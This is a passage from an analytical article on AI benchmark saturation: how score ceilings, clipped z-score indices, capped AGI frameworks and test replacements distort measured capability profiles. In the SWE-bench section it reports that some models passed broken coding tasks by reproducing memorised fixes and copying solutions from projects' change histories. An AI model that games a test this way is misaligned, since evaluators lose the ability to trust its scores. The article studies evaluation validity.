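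Shah wanted to know how best to describe a user to the agent. His reference method listed the user's preferences under separate headings and gave a rule for settling conflicts. He compared it with five alternatives: no description, a search through the user's past decisions, one merged profile, the separate headings without the rule, and the full description with worked examples added. For each comparison he calculated the smallest true difference that 47 tasks would detect 80% of the time. He counted a comparison as resolved only if the observed difference was larger.

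| Model | Average score with the reference method | Tasks with a perfect score | Comparisons resolved | Gain from worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.710 | 2 of 47 | 5 of 5 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 0.828 | 8 of 47 | 3 of 5 | 0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.954 | 35 of 47 | 2 of 5 | 0.002 |

The test could detect fewer differences for stronger models. The worked examples seem to help only the weakest model, but a model that already has full marks on 35 of 47 tasks has little room to show a gain. Alternatively, a strong model may not need examples to apply a rule. To separate the two explanations, Shah looked at individual tasks and found that the examples helped more where the model's score left more room to improve, though the correlation was weak (0.24).

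The detection thresholds were smallest for Claude, at 0.017 for the worked examples, because most of its scores were full marks. A reader could mistake these small thresholds for precision. Because there was so little variation to measure, Shah treats the comparison as unresolved and does not conclude that the examples have no effect.

The scores are also rough. GPT-4o graded the plans, and its grades on individual constraints agreed only modestly with a second AI judge's. Claude attempted each task once, while the other two models attempted each five times. But the counts of perfect scores differ so much that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

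Shah concludes that the remedy is harder tasks, not more of the same. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, among other remedies. The two recommendations suit different problems. More items of suitable difficulty narrow the uncertainty around each score, which helps when top systems are close together in the middle of the scale. If a model already gets almost every item right, more items of the same kind mostly add right answers.

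### When the narrowing is real

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral. They argue that if a test is valid and measures a clearly defined skill, top systems whose scores cluster near its ceiling may have mastered the task. This is the main objection to calling convergence illusory, and it is right for some skills.

Adding two two-digit numbers is a bounded skill, with only 8,100 possible problems. Reading a clock face to the nearest minute is another, with 720 possible times. Suppose a system scores 95% on addition and 50% on clocks in one year, then 100% and 98% in the next. The gap falls from 45 points to 2, and this convergence is real. No system can add two-digit numbers better than perfectly, so a harder test of the same skill could not reveal a larger lead in addition.

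The item response model from the previous section does not fit well when a skill can be fully mastered. Its ability scale has no upper limit, which is useful when a test leaves out the hardest problems in a domain. But for a skill that can be fully mastered, converting the percentage of problems solved to log-odds would suggest progress after there is nothing more to learn, so the percentage itself is the better measure.

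Even a bounded skill can look finished too early. A system that answers 100 of 100 items correctly could still have an error rate of about 3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. A system with a 1% error rate would get full marks on a 100-item test about 37% of the time. If a company used it to process a million sums, it would get about 10,000 wrong, compared with about 100 for a system with a 0.01% error rate. The items also need to cover the whole skill, since a system that gets full marks on clocks with Arabic numerals may fail on clocks with Roman numerals.

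Mathematics as a whole can't be finished, because there are always harder problems. Scores of 98% and 99% on MATH-500 are good evidence that the leading systems can solve most problems of that kind, but little evidence about whether one of those systems is much better than another at proving new theorems. If systems reached 99% on both a mathematics test and a visual puzzle test, the gap between the two scores would have closed, but the gap in ability between the two domains might not have.

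Whether a saturated test means a solved task depends on how broadly an analyst defines the domain. "Problems like those in MATH-500" may be solved, but charts of capability profiles usually label the domain "mathematics". Convergence in the narrower domain is real but less interesting than convergence across mathematics, which tied scores on MATH-500 don't prove. If a harder test separates systems that tied on the old one, the old test did not cover the domain's full range of difficulty.

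The narrow definition is reasonable for practical questions. A school that needs help marking algebra homework gains nothing from a system's ability to do research mathematics as well. One way of choosing domains, described earlier, is to use the tasks that people bring to the models. If those tasks stay the same, a system that has mastered them has closed a real gap for its users. But people may bring harder tasks as systems improve, and the old tasks would then no longer represent what they want.

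### Ceilings below 100%

A test can also saturate before scores come near 100%, if some of its items reject good answers. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test of 500 tasks, is the best-documented case. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report or request along with the code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests.

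The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

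In 49 of the 82 tasks, the hidden tests required details that the description did not mention. One task asked for a program to read Python's type annotations, but its tests also required a function named "get_annotation", so a model that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One mathematical task described a single bug, while its tests covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The remaining 7 had miscellaneous problems.

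If no system could pass those 82 tasks, the highest achievable score would be 418 of 500, or 83.6%, and the best score would be within 3 points of it. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 log-odds units when measured against a ceiling of 100%, but 1.25 units against a ceiling of 83.6%. A profile that included this test could therefore show programming slowing down, and weaker domains catching up, when the faulty tasks caused much of the apparent slowdown.

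The true ceiling is uncertain in both directions. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Some models can also pass faulty tasks, because the projects are public and the models' developers train on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced the parameter.

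To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task across 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI concluded that gains on the test increasingly reflect exposure during training, and it stopped reporting the results. The examples are convincing for those tasks, but they don't show how many of the 80.9 points come from memory.

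OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter marked 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the test. A review with five engineers per task judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

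If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be between about 66% and 73%. But one system scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, at most 531 of those were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' higher count, it passed at least 105.

Some hidden tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark. Models may also have found the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

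On this test, overly strict items lower models' scores, and lax or leaked items inflate them. Replacing 100% with a lower ceiling corrects only for the strict items. An analyst would have to remove the broken tasks and rescore the models on the rest, and memorised solutions to the remaining tasks would still inflate the scores.

### Differences behind equal scores

Harder tests are slow and expensive to build. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026, examines whether old tests can still provide useful information. Two systems may solve the same problem differently, and the transcripts of their attempts, which record each model's reasoning, messages and tool use, preserve the difference.

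*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) simulates saturation with past models and existing tests in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. It groups models by the half-year of their release and uses each group as a reference for predicting the abilities of the next. An item counts as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. The paper measures each new model's ability by applying an item response model to the remaining, harder items. It then tries to predict that ability from up to 100 saturated items per domain, using only transcripts in which the model answered correctly, so differences in accuracy on those items cannot contribute to the prediction.

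The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which a language model read two correct solutions to the same problem and decided which came from the more capable system. These judgments were converted into positions on the ability scale using comparisons among reference models of known ability. The baseline ignored the transcripts and gave every new model the average ability of the reference group.

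The table shows the mean squared error of the predictions for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.

| Domain | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

After taking square roots, the typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. Three other methods had overall errors between 0.86 and 1.01. They used simple features such as transcript length, numerical summaries of the text, or a judge's score for one transcript at a time.

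The fivefold improvement somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the baseline doesn't account for newer models being better in general. In coding, the models chosen from early 2026 were on average about 1 unit more capable than those from late 2025, so a forecast that extended the trend would have removed part of the baseline's error. In science and mathematics, the advantage over the baseline was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for uncertainty in the predictions.

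Still, models that had all answered the easy items correctly differed on the hard ones, and their correct answers contained signs of the difference. In these domains, the skill extended beyond the saturated items, so saturation did not mean the task was solved. A bounded skill such as two-digit addition would offer no harder items on which to check a prediction.

The signs are harder to find without the models' reasoning, which commercial developers often do not release. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the judge, the error rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. The method still beat the baseline for all six closed commercial models that they tested on coding with the reasoning hidden.

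Its results also cannot simply be combined into a capability profile. The item response model places all systems within a domain on a common scale, but it fits each domain separately. A unit of ability in mathematics may not equal a unit in coding, so the difference between the two estimates does not measure spread across domains.

The method failed most seriously in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared. In mathematics, its mean squared error was 0.24 for three conventional models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose ability it underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37. Over the five half-years from early 2024 to early 2026, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests on mathematics and science.

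An analyst using this method at the time to extend a saturated mathematics test would have missed much of a sharp advance. The method relied on patterns of ability in the previous generation of models, so it was least accurate when the next generation worked differently. If other domains were improving more steadily, the corrected profile would still have made capabilities look more even than they were.

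## Ceilings inside the statistics that measure unevenness

Researchers reduce a capability profile to a single measure of unevenness by converting the scores to a common unit and then summarising them. Either step can add its own ceiling. The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues proposed in January 2026 has a ceiling by design. In their worked example, this ceiling and that of a mathematics test together made the reported result unavoidable.

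### How the index works

The calculation has three steps.

1. For each task, subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. The result is a z-score, which is the model's distance from the human average in human standard deviations.
2. Choose a limit, C, and replace any z-score above C with C and any below −C with −C. Statisticians call this clipping, or Winsorization. Morris and colleagues give 3 as an example of a limit.
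3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all tasks.

In symbols:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (model score − human average) / human standard deviation))

index = √[average of (z′ − average z′)²]

A model with the same z-score on every task has an index of 0. The highest possible index is C, for a model with z-scores of C on half the tasks and −C on the other half. Without clipping, one result far above human level could dominate the index. If no human can do a task, the human scores are all 0 and so is their standard deviation, so a model that can do it could get an infinite z-score.

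Morris and colleagues based their Gemini comparison on two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, on which humans averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract visual puzzles, on which humans averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

| Model | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | Mathematics z-score | ARC-AGI-1 | Puzzle z-score | Index |
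|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between their z-scores. It fell by 0.60, which led to the conclusion that Gemini was becoming smoother.

### Why the index had to fall

The maximum AIME score, 15, is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average. With Gemini 3 Pro's puzzle score at 0.47, even full marks in mathematics would have given an index of only 1.01. The table shows the index that other mathematics results would have given with the same puzzle score.

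| Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics result | z-score | Index |
|---|---|---|
| No better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's | 1.99 | 0.76 |
| Actual result | 2.29 | 0.91 |
| Full marks | 2.50 | 1.01 |
| Best possible on an AIME with no maximum, clipped at 3 | 3.00 | 1.26 |
| Result needed to keep the index at 1.50 | 3.48 | 1.50 |

Progress in mathematics could therefore put the index only between 0.76 and 1.01, below its previous value of 1.50. Even a drop to 0 out of 15 would have put it at 1.13. Gemini 3 Pro would have needed about 18.4 marks, on a test with a maximum of 15, to keep the index at 1.50.

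A harder mathematics test would not have solved the problem, because the clip would have reduced 3.48 to 3. With the AIME's maximum score, the index had to fall once the puzzle score passed about 53%. A test with no maximum score would have raised that threshold to about 64%, almost exactly the human average, with the clip still at 3.

However many tasks are added, the index still can't exceed half the distance between the lowest z-score and C. If C is 3, the index is at most 1.5 when the model's weakest task is at the human average, and at most 0.5 when it is 2 standard deviations above. A model that beats the human average by 3 standard deviations on one task and by 30 on another has an index of 0. The index therefore shrinks toward 0 as a model becomes strongly superhuman at everything, however unequal its strengths are.

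Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the clip imposes a "somewhat arbitrary ceiling" and suggest tying it to a human percentile. The 99th percentile corresponds to a limit of about 2.3 and the 99.9th to about 3.1. Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics z-score of 2.29 is already almost at the lower limit. With the higher limit, the index could have reached 1.31, still short of 1.50.

Raising the limit further would not change the tests' own maximum scores. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME 2025 but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model that answered everything correctly on both would have an index of 0.47. That unevenness reflects how far each test's maximum is above the human average. Models have since moved closer to perfect scores. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-1, scoring 90.5%. With that score,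 the index could not exceed 0.67, even if the model scored perfectly on AIME 2025.

The choice of human comparison group also affects the index. Morris and colleagues describe the AIME group as experts but don't describe the puzzle group that way. Suppose they had compared the mathematics scores with those of ordinary adults who averaged 1 mark out of 15, with a standard deviation of 1. Both Gemini models would have been more than 12 standard deviations above that average, and the clip would have set both to 3. The index would have fallen from 2.01 to 1.26, entirely because of the puzzle scores.

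Gemini's profile may still have narrowed. The rise from 41% to 75% on the puzzles is large, and the test had room left to measure it. Morris and colleagues also call the scenario simplified, say that they do not endorse the two benchmarks, and leave the measurement of real models to future research. But the problem is in the method, and it would remain even if the index covered 50 tasks.

### The median-based alternative

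Morris and colleagues also suggest using the median absolute deviation, which is much less sensitive to outliers than the standard deviation. It is the median of the values' distances from their own median. They do not specify where in the calculation it would go, though the choice matters.

The median absolute deviation could replace the standard deviation across tasks in step 3. In the two-task example, this would change nothing, because both z-scores are equally far from their midpoint. The index would still fall from 1.50 to 0.91. With more tasks, the measure could miss jaggedness altogether. For a model with z-scores of −2.0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.5, the standard deviation is 1.43, but the median absolute deviation is only 0.1, because three of the five scores lie close together. The measure ignores outliers, which in a capability profile are the peaks and valleys that people want to know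 about.

The median absolute deviation could instead replace the human standard deviation in step 1, with the human median replacing the average. That would change the size of the unit, but full marks on the AIME would still be a fixed number of units above the human median. If more than half of the people tested got the same score, as might happen on a very easy task, the median absolute deviation would be 0 and the z-score undefined, even if the standard deviation were not 0.

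### Charts that set human performance to 100%

Many charts use a simpler conversion and divide the model's score by the human score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* plots the best model of each year this way, as a percentage of the human baseline on 11 benchmarks. A value of 105% means the model scored 5% higher than the human baseline.

Such a scale has no fixed top, but each test on it does, because a perfect score equals 100 divided by the human percentage. People score 90.1% on ClockBench, so no model can go above 111%. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer, they score about 72%, so the maximum is 139%. If people scored 95% on a test, a model with a perfect score would appear at 105%, as if it were only slightly better than people. A line that flattens a little above 100% may therefore mean either that models have stopped improving at roughly human level or that they have reached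 the test's maximum score.

Some scales go further and count everything above human level as 100%. Percentile scales fall in between. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a second Google DeepMind framework, proposes reporting the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms. A system that beats everyone in the sample can't score any higher.

The four Gemini scores show how much the choice of scale matters. The table gives the gap between mathematics and puzzles for each model on six scales. The percentile scale uses Morris and colleagues' assumption that human scores follow a normal curve.

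| Scale | Gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gap for Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of full marks | 47 | 20 | −57% |
| Human standard deviations | 3.01 | 1.81 | −40% |
| Percentage of people outperformed | 82 | 31 | −63% |
| Percentage of the human average | 148 | 112 | −24% |
| Percentage of the human average, capped at 100% | 36 | 0 | −100% |
| Log-odds | 2.36 | 1.85 | −22% |

The gap narrows on all six, by about a fifth in the smallest case and completely in the largest. Gemini 3 Pro looks perfectly even on the capped scale because it beats the human average on both tests, although it scores more than twice that average in mathematics and only 17% above it on the puzzles.

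Of the six statistics, only log-odds have no maximum, and the evidence is weakest on that scale. Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics result comes from a 15-question exam and has a standard error of about 1.2 units, more than twice the 0.51-unit fall in the gap. The example is compatible with a profile that narrowed, stayed the same or widened.

### Capped domains in *A Definition of AGI*

The best-known capped profile comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive breadth and depth of a well-educated adult. The paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of ability tests, to divide cognition into ten domains. Each domain contributes at most 10 points to a total of 100.

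| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Evaluators award points for reaching thresholds. A model earns the 2 points for arithmetic by scoring above 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It earns full points for algebra by scoring above 90% on the algebra part of MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes, and full points for geometry by scoring above 95% on the geometry part. The hardest mathematics in the scheme is undergraduate probability and multivariable calculus. GPT-5 has all 10 points for mathematics, so a later system that proved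 new theorems would score no higher.

The science score also has a cap that ignores breadth. A model earns 1 point for proficiency in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and 2 points for proficiency in two, but a third adds nothing. Proficiency means a 5, the top grade, on the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they are testing for "appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject."

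For induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples, they use Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. A model scores 0 below the 50th human percentile, 1 from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 at the 90th or above. They score verbal and visual versions separately, so induction is worth up to 4 points. The 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the human average, a much lower cap than the 3 in the DeepMind example. The steps also hide progress between thresholds. On either version, a model that climbed from the 50th percentile to the 89th would gain no points, but reaching the 90th would raise its score from 1 to 2.

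The standard deviation across the ten domain scores rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, partly because GPT-4 scored zero in four domains and little in the others. Further progress must eventually reduce this spread because each domain is capped at 10 points. For an average domain score of m, the standard deviation cannot exceed √[m × (10 − m)]. This limit is 5.0 points at GPT-5's average of 5.7, but it falls below 3.1 when the total score exceeds 89 and reaches 0 at 100. As a system approaches AGI on this definition, its scores will therefore appear to become more uniform, even if its mathematical ability is far beyond any human's.

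Other research also uses capped scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes its figures for a frontier model from this framework and uses the general knowledge score to represent one of the broad abilities in its theory. GPT-5 is only 1 point below the maximum on that score, so anyone who treats the score as a measure of all knowledge can observe almost no further growth.

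Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that strong domains can make up for missing ones in a plain average, and uses the same scores to build a measure that penalises imbalance. It raises each domain score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values give more weight to weak domains. He then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score drops from 58 (he uses a total 1 point higher) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

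This helps to expose weak domains but cannot detect unevenness above human level, because it treats 100 in every domain as the ideal. A score of 0 would reduce some of the averages to 0, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive constant. The size of that constant is arbitrary but affects the results. With p at 0, which gives the geometric mean, GPT-5 scores 16. It would have scored about 39 if Fourati had replaced its 0 for long-term memory storage with 1%.

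### What caps are good for

Hendrycks and colleagues designed their framework to test whether a system has reached the level of a well-educated adult in every domain, not to measure how far apart its abilities are. They explicitly exclude the combined expertise of all such adults from that standard. The caps are correct for this purpose, because being able to prove theorems does not make up for lacking long-term memory.

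Removing the caps would make the total a worse measure. If GPT-5 could earn 30 points for mathematics instead of 10, its total would rise from 57 to 77 without any improvement in memory or vision. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a capped total can mislead, because a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage and suffer from a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend reporting the full profile alongside the total. The standard deviation of that system's scores would be 3.0 points, the largest possible for a total of 90, so the problem would still be visible in the spread.

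*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, supports this use. It rates definitions of this kind highly for naming the human group precisely, and notes that the systems tested in 2025 fail because the definition requires parity across the whole profile. It criticizes the definition for not settling whether performing well when prompted is enough.

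Burnell and colleagues use human levels in a similar way. They expect a system that scores below the human median in even one of their ten faculties to struggle with at least some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half of their proposed sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They also describe a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty. Requiring a system to match the best person in the sample would be stricter, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Each of these levels is a minimum that a system must reach in every faculty, so how far it exceeds the minimum in its best faculty makes no difference.

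A fall in the spread of capped scores can therefore be good evidence that a system is catching up with people where it was behind, but it is poor evidence that the system's abilities are becoming more equal, because the strongest ones may have risen above the cap.

Morris and colleagues suggest that policymakers use their unevenness index to track which peaks are growing fastest, such as a sudden advance in finding software vulnerabilities that could put power grids or banks at risk. But the index clips z-scores at 3, so a model that went from 3 to 6 human standard deviations above average at that task would score 3 both times. If its weaker tasks improved in the meantime, the index would fall.

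## What replacing a saturated test does to the measured spread

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one lets strong systems score differently again. But each domain has its own test, so the measured spread after a replacement depends on how hard the new tests are as well as on what the system can do.

### One replacement, worked through

By year 3, the system with the constant 2-unit gap had an ability of 5 in mathematics and 3 in visual puzzles. On the old tests, both with a difficulty of 0, it scores 99.3% and 95.3%, only 4.1 points apart. The table shows what it would score with the same abilities on other pairs of tests.

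| Tests replaced | Difficulty (mathematics) | Difficulty (puzzles) | Mathematics score | Puzzle score | Mathematics lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 4.1 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 4.1 |
| Mathematics only | 6 | 0 | 26.9% | 95.3% | −68.4 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 68.4 |

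Two new tests of difficulty 4 restore the 46.2-point spread that the system showed in year 1, which is the largest a 2-unit gap can produce. Two tests of difficulty 8 match each other equally well, but they are so hard that scores fall near the floor and the spread shrinks to 4.1 points again.

Strong domains tend to saturate first, so developers may well replace the mathematics test and keep the puzzle test. If the new mathematics test has difficulty 6, the system scores 68 points lower in mathematics than on the puzzles, even though it is stronger in mathematics. An analyst who knew only the scores would conclude that the profile had become very uneven and that mathematics was the system's weaker domain.

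On the logistic curve, the distortion has a simple form:

log-odds gap = (ability in mathematics − ability in puzzles) − (difficulty of mathematics test − difficulty of puzzles test)

When the tests are equally difficult, the second bracket is 0 and the log-odds gap equals the underlying gap. If the mathematics test is harder by less than 2 units, mathematics still scores higher, but its lead looks too small. At exactly 2 units the system looks equally capable in both areas, and beyond that the order reverses. An easier mathematics test exaggerates the lead, as in the last row.

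Harder tests restore lost range, but the spread in raw percentages can be trusted to widen again in the right direction only if the replacement tests are equally difficult. Comparing difficulty requires a common scale. If that scale is based on people, test developers would have to give both tests to the same group and check that the group finds them equally hard.

### The jump, and how splicing hides it

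The next table follows the same system for five years. In year 3, test developers introduce new tests of difficulty 4 in both domains. The last two columns give the measured gap in points on each pair of tests. The underlying gap is 2 units throughout.

| Year | Ability in mathematics | Ability in puzzles | Gap on old tests | Gap on new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 46.2 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
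| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.1 | 46.2 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

On a fixed panel of old tests, the gap disappears. On a refreshed panel, which switches to the new tests in year 3, it falls from 46.2 points to 4.1, jumps back to 46.2 and falls to 4.1 again. Whether the profile seems to converge or diverge depends on which dates an analyst compares. It seems to converge from year 1 to year 3 on the old tests. It seems to diverge from year 3 on the old tests to year 4 on the new ones, because the gap widens from 4.1 points to 22.2.

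The jump is easy to see if both pairs of tests appear for year 3, but splicing the old and new scores into one series hides it. Shifting each new series to start where the old one ended adds 26.2 points to every new mathematics score and 68.4 to every new puzzle score. The lines then run smoothly through year 3, but in year 4 the spliced scores are 121.5 for mathematics and 141.5 for puzzles, so the weaker domain appears to have overtaken the stronger one by 20 points. The new puzzle score rises faster that year only because it starts lower on the curve. The error is larger if the analyst multiplies each new series by a constant instead of shifting it, which gives spliced scores of 129 for mathematics and 259 for puzzles.

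Many charts splice tests together without any calculation, by drawing one line labelled "mathematics" through the best score on whichever test is current. If developers replace only the mathematics test, with one of difficulty 4, the system scores 99.3% in mathematics and 95.3% on puzzles in year 3, and the two scores swap in year 4. The spread is 4.1 points in both years, so a chart of the spread alone would show no break.

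Splicing in log-odds works in this example because each new series needs a shift of exactly 4 units. But the method needs a reliable old score in the year of the change, when the old test is least informative. On a 100-item test, a system with an expected score of 99.3% would get every item right about half the time, which would make its log-odds undefined. Anyone tracking AI progress in mathematics and abstract puzzles has to compare scores across similar changes, because harder tests such as FrontierMath and newer versions of ARC-AGI have replaced earlier ones.

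### From GLUE to SuperGLUE

GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks with a single average score, is an early example of a benchmark that was quickly replaced. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced its successor when GLUE was little more than a year old. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the estimated 87.1 for non-expert humans, and it beat the human estimate on four of the nine tasks.

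BERT, a 2018 Google language model, scored 80.2 on GLUE, 6.9 points below the human estimate. On SuperGLUE's eight tasks, it scored 69.0, 20.8 points below the human estimate of 89.8. The gap grew because the tasks had changed. Some of that growth was deliberate, since SuperGLUE's developers dropped candidate tasks that were too easy for their machine baselines.

Human scores also varied from task to task, so the new tasks were not matched in difficulty. The table compares two of these tasks, using a version of BERT with extra training on related data.

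| Task | BERT with extra training | Human estimate | Distance from human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two texts?) | 69.5 | 80.0 | 10.5 |
| COPA (which of two statements is the cause or effect?) | 73.8 | 100.0 | 26.2 |

The model scores only 4.3 points higher on COPA than on WiC, but it trails people by much more on COPA. An analyst who used raw scores as a capability profile would have judged the model nearly even on the two tests.

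SuperGLUE kept one GLUE task unchanged, Recognizing Textual Entailment, which asks whether one text follows from another. Because the data and format are the same, scores on this task can be compared across the two benchmarks. The best systems had risen from about 56% to 86.3% on it since GLUE's launch, while people scored 93.6%. SuperGLUE also kept the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to, but changed its format. Systems with specially generated training data had reached 90.4% on GLUE's version. BERT scored 64.3% on SuperGLUE's version, slightly below the 65.1% that a system would get by always giving the most common answer. Both the format and the system differ between these two scores, so a trend line joining them would be meaningless.

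SuperGLUE lasted little longer than GLUE. Esposito and Zhang cite a finding that systems passed human level on it within eighteen months.

### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, was the standard test of general knowledge for several years. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in March 2023, and leading models still scored between 86% and 87% in early 2024. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) blamed this plateau on questions that needed little reasoning, errors in the answer key and having only four answer options. They removed 5,886 easy questions, added harder ones from other sources, raised the number of options to as many as ten and had experts review the result. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines.

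They tested the same models on both versions. The table gives the results for two OpenAI models when they reasoned step by step before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4-Turbo | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.7% | 86.5% | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| MMLU-Pro | 72.6% | 63.7% | 8.9 | 0.41 |

The gap in points is four times as wide on the new test. (The paper elsewhere reports an MMLU gap of about 1 point.) The models' lower position on the logistic curve explains only part of the increase. If the log-odds gap had stayed at 0.20, GPT-4-Turbo would have scored about 68.4%, 4.2 points below GPT-4o's 72.6%.

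The rest could come from a ceiling below 100% on MMLU. If the highest achievable MMLU score were about 93%, the log-odds gap on MMLU would also be 0.41. Reviewers found 350 wrong answers and 385 unsuitable questions among the MMLU questions that survived the filter, together about 5% of the original test, so a ceiling somewhat below 100% is plausible. MMLU-Pro may also measure a different ability. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro but only 1.5 on MMLU, so the wider gap may partly reflect a larger lead in reasoning than in knowledge. The total scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

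The GLUE and MMLU comparisons mainly show spread between systems, or between systems and people. A harder test can also reveal differences across domains that the ceiling had hidden. But when two models take the same test, its difficulty cancels out in the comparison of their log-odds. Under the simple model, a harder test can therefore widen or narrow the gap between their scores but cannot reverse it. Difficulty does not cancel across domains, so replacing a test can change which domain looks stronger.

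MMLU-Pro applied the same rules to every subject when it replaced MMLU, but the rules affected the subjects very differently.

| Subject | MMLU questions removed as too easy | Share of MMLU-Pro questions from MMLU | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16% | 63% | 62.8% | 76.1% |
| Physics | 27% | 32% | 61.0% | 74.7% |
| Engineering | 38% | 7% | 35.9% | 55.0% |
| History | 57% | 100% | 67.7% | 70.1% |
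| Law | 35% | 100% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Psychology | 55% | 62% | 78.3% | 79.2% |

Only 67 of the 969 engineering questions come from MMLU. The rest come from a website of science and engineering problems that require long calculations, and Wang, Ma and colleagues attribute the low engineering scores largely to these questions. GPT-4o scores 15 points lower in engineering than in history, but that gap is therefore weak evidence about which subject it handles better.

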